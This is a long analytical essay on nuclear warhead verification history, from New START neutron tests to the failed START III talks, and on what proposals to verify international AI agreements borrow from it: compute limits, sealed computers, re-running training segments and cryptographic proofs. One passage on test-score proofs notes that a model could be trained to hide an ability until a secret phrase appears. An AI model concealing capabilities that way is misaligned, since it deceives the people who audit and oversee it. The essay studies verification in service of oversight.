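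This was a simple template comparison on real warheads, with no information barrier. But the inspectors assumed the warheads were real and only checked whether a canister held one warhead or three. According to Sandia's *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that inspectors later used the same detectors under START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, but for a different purpose. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024), each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, choosing one missile each time and counting its warheads. A host that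 wanted to exceed the limit might claim that one of the objects on the missile was not a warhead. New START's annex on inspections, which NTI reproduces, explains how the host could support such a claim:

1. The host's staff measure the background neutrons twice, at least 50 metres from the front of the missile. The average of the two counts is b.
2. The parties calculate a comparison number, b + 4√b, and round it up.
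3. The inspectors choose a point on the object. The host's staff place the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres away and measure twice.
4. If the average of these two counts is no higher than the comparison number, the object counts as non-nuclear. If it is higher, the inspectors record that in their report.

If b is 100, the comparison number is 140. Chance alone makes the difference between two such averages vary by about √b, or 10, so a harmless object would fail roughly once in 30,000 tests.

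The test is also sensitive enough to detect plutonium. A kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons a second. At 2 metres, a detector with the minimum sensitivity that the annex sets for Russian equipment would register about 360 of them in 150 seconds, the longest permitted count. The margin 4√b is at most about 85, because the parties normally have to find another place to measure if the background exceeds 450 counts. This calculation ignores shielding. The test would be much less sensitive to highly enriched uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons.

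The annex gives the host, not the inspector, the right to make this measurement. An inspector cannot ask to measure an object that the host declares a warhead. The host may also put up shields so that neutrons from the real warheads don't reach the detector, or move those warheads 50 metres away.

Researchers have since extended this approach from missiles to storage sites. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a field experiment in which inspectors checked that items were non-nuclear under a hypothetical agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from certain bases. The organisers based the procedures partly on New START but added measurements with active radiation sources.

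### From Helsinki to Shenzhen

Governments came closest to requiring more than this in March 1997, when Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on the outline of a new treaty, START III. Under the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), each side would reduce its strategic warheads to between 2,000 and 2,500 by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures on the transparency of warhead inventories and "the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads".

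Formal negotiations were to begin once START II, signed in 1993, entered into force, but it never did. NTI reports that the two sides held consultations from 1997 until the autumn of 2000 and exchanged draft texts that year. PONARS Eurasia's *The Prospects for ABM Treaty Modification* describes a deadlock in which the United States wanted to amend the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused to discuss it. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) added that the US Senate was unlikely to approve any agreement restricting missile defences.

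The two sides also disagreed about numbers. *START III and the ABM Treaty* (2000) reports that Russia wanted a limit of 1,500 or even 1,000 warheads, because it would be unable to maintain more than about 1,400 under START II. The United States was reluctant to go much below the START II level. None of these disputes was about how to measure a warhead, and START III failed before the two governments had to settle that question.

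In May 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no detailed counting rules, elimination procedures or verification provisions (Congressional Research Service, 2005). According to the Arms Control Association, Secretary of State Colin Powell testified that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures", because Russia was no longer the threat that determined the size of American forces.

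Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the decision in remarks printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both countries had already announced the cuts, so in his view neither had any reason to cheat, and a verification system would only give them another reason to argue about compliance. No earlier treaty had required destroying warheads. Rumsfeld also argued that no reduction is truly irreversible, because a country can always rebuild its arsenal if it is willing to spend enough (Garamone, 2002). Some senators objected. John Kerry warned that unverified destruction could make it easier for terrorists to obtain nuclear material, according to RFE/RL.

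START I was still in force, and its monitoring helped to some extent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). But its counting rules assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads, whatever the missile actually carried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that in July 2009 the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START I's rules, while the Pentagon put the number below the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200. START I's figures therefore could not show whether either side had met that limit. New START fixed this by having inspectors count the warheads actually on a missile.

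New START did not cover tactical weapons or warheads in storage. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to include them by offering to extend the treaty if Russia froze its total number of warheads. That October, Russia offered a one-year freeze as a political commitment, provided the United States made no further demands. The United States wanted to define what the freeze covered and verify it, and the talks ended without a deal. In February 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years without a freeze.

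Both countries halted the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). The United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Exactly six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were holding no talks. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that a replacement would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms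 Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable.

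China has less reason than the United States and Russia to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. Xi's statement before the talks did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, which is a mildly hopeful sign. But as of early December 2026, the three countries are not negotiating any warhead limits that inspectors could verify.

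### The uranium purchase

The United States and Russia did accept long and intrusive monitoring under a commercial agreement. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons. Russian plants diluted the uranium into reactor fuel before shipping it, and deliveries ended in 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion, starting when its nuclear industry badly needed money. American power companies got fuel, and the American government could see weapons material being made unusable in weapons.

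VCDNP describes a combination of on-site monitoring, radiation measurements, document checks and continuous monitoring. American monitors visited the Russian plants and used portable gamma detectors to check how enriched the uranium was. Later, instruments on the pipes continuously measured enrichment and flow where the weapons uranium met the diluting material. The readings had to be consistent, because the uranium-235 flowing in must equal the uranium-235 flowing out:

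F₁e₁ + F₂e₂ = (F₁ + F₂)e₃

F₁ and F₂ are the flows of weapons uranium and diluting uranium, e₁ and e₂ are their shares of uranium-235, and e₃ is the share in the mixture. In rounded figures, mixing 1 kilogram of uranium at 90% with 30 kilograms at 1.5% gives 31 kilograms at about 4.4%. If a plant secretly used uranium enriched to only 20%, it would have to mix each kilogram with just over 5 kilograms of diluting uranium to get the same product, and the difference would show in the flow readings.

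The monitoring was easier to accept than a warhead inspection. Processing the uranium destroyed the shape of the weapon parts, and with it much of the design information. The buyer also had a commercial reason to check what it was paying for, and Russia stood to lose billions of dollars by refusing. Russian monitors, in turn, visited American plants to check that the fuel went to civilian use.

However, the agreement did not confirm warheads or their dismantlement. Monitors could establish that the uranium was weapons-grade, but not whether it had come from a warhead. The agreement covered uranium rather than weapons, as did the American disarmament offer behind Field Test 34.

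### Six explanations

Unfinished technology was probably not the main obstacle. If it had been, negotiators would have tried to confirm warheads and given up when the instruments fell short. That partly describes the Trilateral Initiative, which ended with authentication unresolved. But START III failed over missile defences and numbers, and the Moscow Treaty's negotiators did not adopt even the inspection methods they already had. In the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, the two sides also agreed to measure warheads, though they did not settle the measurement procedures until December 1989.

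That precedent has limits, because a neutron counter is much simpler than an information barrier. Unfinished technology may also have discouraged proposals, since officials who know that nobody has authenticated a barrier are less likely to propose a treaty that needs one. This is plausible but hard to test, because ideas that officials never propose leave few records.

The Soviet Union let American inspectors record neutrons from real warheads in 1989, so secrecy rules cannot have been an absolute bar. Hosts can also change their classification rules, as the United States did when it declassified the mass threshold used at Los Alamos. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a firmer constraint, but mainly when inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons. Secrecy better explains which kinds of measurement states accepted. Both INF and New START relied on crude neutron counts, and New START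 let the host shield its warheads from the detector. Secrecy also prevented some talks from starting, as when Russia declined even to discuss exchanging warhead totals in 1995.

A third explanation is that counting launchers was enough, and this explains most of the treaties that governments signed. VCDNP writes that past treaties aimed mainly to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in a bunker cannot be used in one. A ceiling on deployed warheads also gives the host no reason to present a fake warhead. The host is more likely to cheat by passing off a real warhead as something harmless, which New START's neutron test addresses.

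Large arsenals have also made hidden warheads less important. A hundred extra warheads would add about 2% to an arsenal of 5,000 but double an arsenal of 100. Many experts therefore expect verification to become stricter as arsenals shrink, though Cliff and colleagues point out that it has not done so steadily. START I had detailed inspections, the Moscow Treaty had none of its own, and New START brought them back.

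But in 1997 and 2020 American officials wanted to go beyond deployed weapons, so they evidently did not think that counting launchers would always be enough. Counting launchers reveals little about how many warheads a state has in storage. The Moscow Treaty is a harder case, because it limited warheads without any inspections that could check the limit. The American government decided that it did not need to know whether the limit was being met.

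Bad relations explain why inspections did not resume after the pandemic and why nothing replaced New START, but not the earlier cases. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the INF measurements while they were still rivals. In 2002, the Bush administration cited much better relations as an argument against verification. Better relations make inspections easier to arrange but can also make them seem unnecessary. VCDNP rejects the claim that states must trust each other before they can negotiate, because the purpose of verification is to do without trust.

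No agreement ever gave the laboratories a customer with definite requirements, which explains why finished equipment such as the AVNG went unused. The INF detectors and the uranium monitors support this explanation, because in both cases working instruments followed an agreement. But the explanation is nearly circular, since a treaty that does not require warhead confirmation will not use equipment for it. It leaves open why governments never signed a treaty that did require it. The reason was the dispute over missile defences and numbers in the case of START III, and the Bush administration's own preference in the case of the Moscow Treaty.

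VCDNP calls costs and operational burdens the main reason the United States and Russia let START I lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START instead, which cut the number of inspection types from nine to two. Inspecting warheads would probably be even more disruptive. But cost did not stop START III, and governments will accept a heavy burden if they get enough in return. Under the uranium purchase, both countries put up with monitors in their plants for two decades.

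### A missing treaty and a missing method

The recorded reasons for the lack of a treaty are therefore mainly political, and a better instrument would not have settled any of the disputes involved. Most agreements limited deployed weapons, which did not require warhead confirmation. The one detailed plan to go beyond such limits failed over other issues, and the next administration did not want verification. The 2020 talks are the only case here in which verification itself was a central dispute, and the two sides had not yet started choosing instruments.

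The lack of a usable method is a separate problem, and START III would probably have exposed it. Suppose the two sides had signed that treaty in 2000 and required inspectors to confirm warheads before destruction, with the cuts still due by the end of 2007. They would have had the six-attribute machine from Los Alamos, which nobody had authenticated, and from 2001 TRIS, which needed a trusted reference warhead. The AVNG was not complete until 2009. The two governments might have sped up the work to meet the deadline, but they would more likely have relied on seals, cameras and guarded gates, or postponed the deadline.

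A treaty signed today would face much the same problem. Inspectors could check fairly soon that declared non-nuclear objects are non-nuclear, because Russia and the United States have already agreed on equipment and procedures for doing so. Even so, when Sandia modernised the neutron detectors, Russian specialists approved the new model only after lengthy discussions and a 30-day examination. An information barrier is far more complicated and would handle secret data, so the parties should expect its approval to take years and start that work well before the first warhead is due for dismantlement.

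## What AI verification proposals take from warhead research

An agreement to limit AI would raise a problem much like the one in warhead inspection, with the owner of a model in the position of the host. Countries might agree, for example, to stop training models beyond a certain size, or to use only models that have passed agreed safety tests. To show that it is complying, a state or company might have to prove how it trained a model, how much computing the training took, or which model its data centre is running. The most direct way would be to hand over the training data, the code and the weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up most of the model. But anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a rival could learn from the data and code how to build a better one.

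*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, an inspector needs to check that the host produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that they have the required properties, such as a certain test score. For undeclared computing, she needs to check that the declared data centres do no other work and that the host has no secret ones. Warhead inspectors likewise have to check declared items and search for undeclared ones.

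Some of the demand for such checks comes from the people who build the models. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter shows that many developers think the tools are missing, but not that any government would let foreign inspectors use them.

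### Who draws on the nuclear precedent

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American and Soviet limits on missiles, and the bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, though some weaker predecessors did. Baker reached an early and fairly optimistic conclusion that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

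That preparation would require researchers to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

However, none of the systems Baker reviewed had to confirm that an object was a warhead, so they mostly avoided the conflict between proof and secrecy. The private inspection methods Baker wants are the AI equivalent of the information barrier, which no treaty has yet used. The nuclear record therefore supports Baker's advice to start small much more strongly than it supports the hope that private inspection methods will be ready in time.

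Baker relied on a technical design from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most such mechanisms still needed years of research. They suggest that physical access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often make up for missing technology. In Field Test 34, more access to weapons also exposed more secrets. Access may expose fewer secrets in AI verification, because an inspector who counts chips and checks cables does not see the model's weights.

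Because the technology is immature, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification, all of which a cheat would have to defeat. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

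*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. In response to critics who say the two technologies are too different, Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The works deal with the early history of nuclear technology, strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and the review has no separate category for methods of measurement.

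Work from 2026 is more cautious about copying old inspection systems. Uppsala University (2026) calls them insufficient for AI and recommends continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nothing comparable can yet show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to promises about a model's behavior but a weaker one to limits on computing, because inspectors can measure the electricity that chips use.

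Among AI verification proposals, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* borrows most directly from warhead research. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. An August 2026 forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, explains the design for a wider audience.

### How the methods correspond

AI researchers draw some of the parallels below themselves. The others are inferences from how the methods work.

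| Warhead method | AI counterpart | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute with a threshold | Limit on the computing used in training | Inferred |
| Template | Comparing a model or a chip's activity with a recorded reference | Inferred |
| Information barrier | Sealed computers that release only a verdict | Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS |
| Chain of custody | Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre | Hatz and *If you can't trust then verify* compare chips with fissile material; the link to custody is inferred |
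| Inspector's random choice | Re-running random segments of training | Inferred |

A limit on computing resembles an attribute because the parties can discuss it openly and the answer is a yes or a no. In a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²². Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that achieve 40% of this in practice. It would reach the upper limit in about 29 days:

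10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

Like the plutonium threshold, this number is a rough stand-in for what the parties care about. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at the same limit more capable each year, so the parties would have to revise the limit.

For AI models, a hash can serve as the template. The host commits to a model's weights by publishing their hash, and a trusted computer can later check that the model in use has the same hash. The hashes must match exactly, whereas the spectra of two genuine warheads always differ slightly. A match can show, for example, that the host is running the same model that passed a safety test.

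Matching a chip's activity against recordings of permitted work is closer to a radiation template. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of an AI chip and used recordings of the chip answering queries and sitting idle to teach a program what permitted work looks like. The program then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test disguises adapted to the detector.

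As with warheads, a false reference can defeat the test without anyone noticing. Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work that set the alarm level. The program then completely missed one kind of hidden training, yet raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. A trial with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the program still detected it. The inspector therefore needs to control how the reference is made.

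To check secret weights and data, the parties need a computer that can read them but releases only an agreed verdict. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya argues that the warhead record is a reason to stop trying to build jointly trusted chips, because after three decades arms control researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. This matches the history of information barriers, whose designers resorted to a 1970s processor and to circuits made of 500 separate parts. Such equipment can compare two spectra but is far too slow to repeat part of a modern training run.

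Cankaya instead proposes giving each side its own computer. At least three machines, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, sit in sealed rooms inside the host's data centre. They receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers agree. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, are fitted to the optical cables so that both sides can see everything that comes out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, which avoids the dispute over who inspects a shared machine last.

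The host still has to let a foreign computer read its weights, so the proposal relies heavily on the sealed room. No warhead host has accepted such access to its design data. Cankaya writes that even a leak of a few bits to the inspector could matter. The inspector's machine could also leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking the release, so the parties would have to limit the number of such faults.

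Chips need a form of custody too. In Scher and Thiergart's low-technology version, inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and colleagues would also track new chips from the factory and ban anyone from keeping, outside monitored sites, a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The ban works much like tagging warheads, since finding a large unmonitored group of chips is evidence of a violation. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments can track new chips fairly easily. Chips already sold are harder to find, much like old plutonium that was never monitored.

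### Re-running part of a training run

The inspector's random choice is useful for checking a training run, because repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Suppose a host declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit in the draft treaty, and divides the run into 10,000 equal segments. The check could work as follows:

1. During training, the host saves the weights at the start and end of each segment, the state of the training program, and a list of the data used. It hashes these records and gives the codes to the inspector.
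2. The parties then draw the segments to be checked, using a random number that neither could have predicted.
3. The host gives the records for those segments to the trusted computers, which check them against the codes.
4. The computers load the starting weights, repeat the training steps, and compare the result with the final weights in the record.
5. They release only a pass or a fail.

The commitment and the random draw follow *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' claims about how they trained a model. In *SciCheck*, the host commits to the records at intervals and can delete the records for segments that were not drawn, so it never has to store the whole run.

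The checker in *SciCheck* uses the training data directly, which a treaty host would not allow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that repeats chosen steps inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its owner should not be able to read or alter. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this protection does not yet cover several AI chips working together, and the largest training runs use thousands. Sealed rooms like Cankaya's are therefore the more likely place to repeat part of a large training run.

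If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance that she finds at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The exact chances for 10,000 segments are slightly higher, because she never picks the same segment twice. They assume that the re-run always exposes a false segment:

| Segments checked | 100 false (1%) | 10 false (0.1%) | 1 false (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
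| 100 | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

Checking 300 segments means repeating 3% of the run, which would take a sealed facility with 100 of the chips described above about a week. A host that used the chip time of 100 false segments for a secret training run would gain 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Checking 300 segments is therefore quite a good way to catch a host that diverts a significant amount of computing from the run.

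Random sampling is unlikely to catch a host that needs to falsify only one segment. The host could train a stronger model in secret, then report a false segment in which the weights jump from the declared model to the secret one. A sample of 300 segments would miss it 97% of the time. To catch it, the trusted computers could calculate how far the weights moved in every segment, which requires no retraining, before the host deletes the records. The inspector could then always re-run the segments with the largest jumps, along with her random sample.

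The re-run also needs a tolerance, because small rounding differences between computers can change the final weights. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the repeated and recorded results, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. As with the TRIS score, a loose limit lets small changes through, and a strict one rejects honest work. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed, a sample of 300 segments would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate. Repeating a test is safer here than with a warhead, because the host has already committed to the segment's records and gets no new chance to prepare.

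*If you can't trust then verify* says that training is harder to repeat than ordinary use of a finished model. The chips in a large run constantly exchange results, so repeating even a short segment might normally take the whole data centre. Newer training methods let groups of chips work mostly on their own and exchange results only occasionally. The post speculates that inspectors could then re-run one group's work.

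Even if all 300 segments pass, several claims remain unproved. The first segment might have started from a model that the host had already trained in secret, which would make the declared total too low. The parties could prevent this by generating the starting weights from a random number they draw together. A successful re-run also shows only that the weights follow from the data and code, not that the data and code are what they seem. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to test for data and code designed to fool partial re-running.

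The record might also leave out other work that the same chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that the host cannot choose what to commit to. The inspector could later demand the data behind randomly chosen hashes, and 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreports 0.1% of the records. The devices exist only as a design. They would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but would not prevent the work itself. They also would not detect a data centre that the host never declared, which inspectors could find only through chip tracking, whistleblowers or intelligence.

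## How AI models differ from warheads

The argument that AI verification can build on warhead research has five premises. Each describes warheads, and each would also have to be true of AI models:

1. Inspectors can count the secret objects.
2. The objects are hard to copy.
3. An instrument can measure the property that makes them dangerous.
4. The host can let inspectors rely on the measurement without revealing the design.
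5. The parties to the agreement will accept the result.

Even for warheads, laboratories have only partly achieved the fourth, and no treaty has tested the fifth. The first three are much firmer for warheads but fit AI models badly.

### Copying and deleting a model

A state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, and it needs a factory and scarce metal to replace it. An AI model is a file, so it can be copied without changing the original. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the size of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 11 minutes.

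A host can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model either, but it can show that one device no longer holds the model. The inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data and asks for the data back, and a device that returns all of it has no room left for the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research group FAR.AI, mentions a proposal by Baker to use tests of this kind to establish what a data centre is doing. But these tests can't detect a copy on a hard drive stored elsewhere. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

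The usual reply is that a copied file is useless without chips, which are scarce and countable. That argument is strong for training a large model or serving one to millions of people, but weaker for running a few copies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, those chips could hold the 810-gigabyte model.

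Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest strong security to keep the weights from leaving a monitored data centre. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips, mainly to stop scattered groups from training a model together. The limit would slow theft too. A link of 1 megabit a second could carry about 59,000 tokens a second (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), but would need 75 days to carry the 810 gigabytes of weights. The limit helps only if it is in place before anyone copies the weights, and only if nobody carries them out on a drive.

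A warhead's design usually stays the same for years, but a developer can retrain a model, compress it or give it new instructions within days of an inspection. A hash of the weights reveals any change to them, but not whether the change is a harmless correction or a dangerous new skill. The host would have to declare every version, and the parties would need a rule for which changes require a new test. New instructions can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider commit to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing tokens as well as the weights.

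### No equivalent of plutonium

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so an object with neither is not a nuclear weapon. Researchers know of no comparable ingredient in a dangerous AI model. Fujimoto and Benz judged that interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, could not yet provide evidence AI experts would generally accept. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if every security problem is solved.

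Negotiators could settle for properties a host can declare, such as the amount of computing used in training or the score on an agreed test. Warhead researchers took a similar approach when they checked attributes, and the Los Alamos machine would have accepted a plain lump of surplus plutonium as a pit. The failures of a rough rule are more worrying for AI, because a model that stays below the computing limit may still be dangerous, and better algorithms make this more likely over time. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger.

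Cryptography can at least tie a test score to a particular model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the trainer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the trainer cannot train the model on them, and the trainer proves the score without showing the weights. The trainer could still train the model to hide an ability until a secret phrase appears, in which case the proof would be valid but the score would be misleading. Such a trigger would be a software version of the hidden switch in measuring equipment.

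### Who would have to accept the result

Governments have owned all nuclear weapons since they built the first ones. Private companies hold most of the secrets in AI, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. A company has to worry about foreign inspectors, its competitors and perhaps its own government. A government can promise inspections of these companies only if it has the legal power to impose them.

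Inspecting AI companies would have a precedent, because the IAEA has long inspected commercial nuclear plants. Baker lists restrictions on corporate activity among the similarities between nuclear and AI verification. But measuring a power company's fuel doesn't give inspectors the means to compete with it, as access to an AI company's model could. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would probably be less willing to bear the costs of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority.

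Political conditions may matter more than who owns the secrets. Hatz finds that many scholars contrast the shared alarm after Hiroshima with the lack of agreement about AI's risks. One study Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. If that is right, a better proof system would not produce an AI agreement on its own.

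Companies have commercial reasons to develop some of the tools. A proof that a reply came from a particular model would reassure customers and could expose tampering by an insider. According to FAR.AI's report, Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype. Verification is easier to introduce when those who pay for it also benefit, as with the Russian uranium sale.

The pace of AI development is another obstacle. The AVNG took eight years to go from provisional requirements to a complete machine, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. They think a mostly software-based system for checking training could reach a working prototype in about three years. However, their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use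 only part of the network for each token, both of which are increasingly important in leading models. A prototype finished in three years might therefore verify a kind of training that developers have largely replaced.

Software is easier to update than a neutron counter. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a proof system for one family of models and extended it to the next by adding components, without changing the main protocol. The inspector would still have to review each addition.

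### What a computer can prove

AI has an advantage over warheads on the fourth premise. Two measurements of the same warhead always differ a little, but a computer that performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order gets exactly the same result. The parties can repeat a calculation as often as they like, and even one differing digit counts as a mismatch.

Zero-knowledge proofs were also invented for claims of this kind, whereas physicists had to imitate them with bubbles and foils. A model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a classic check by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows why verifying this can be much cheaper than doing it. Suppose the host claims that C is the product of tables A and B. The inspector picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

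A × (B × r) = C × r

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, calculating C in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, but the test takes only 300 million. Solberg's system calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion. With r drawn from the same range, a false C would have at most a 1 in 2.1 billion chance of passing Freivalds's test. Solberg's own method develops a related idea so that the verifier doesn't need the tables. Its chance of error at each round is about 2⁻¹⁰³, under standard cryptographic assumptions. By contrast, a host with ten warheads could have a 19% chance of passing off a hoax in one inspection under the Princeton protocol.

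The difficulty has been the time the host needs to produce a proof, which, according to FAR.AI's report, used to be many orders of magnitude longer than inference, the ordinary running of a trained model. Proving has quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024. Solberg describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

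| System | Model | What one proof checks | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds per passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

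The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ, and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Solberg found that a Sable proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Song estimates that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial setup needs to read the same text.

Proving every reply is too expensive, but proving a sample is not. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. If a host answered a million such requests, the inspector could choose 10,000 at random and have them proved for $640. If the host had used the wrong model for one request in 1,000, the chance of the sample missing every one of those would be less than 1 in 10,000.

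Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve avoids this by hiding the weights, although one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computation because it checks only a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation takes about 6 milliseconds, but each proof must include some of the weights.

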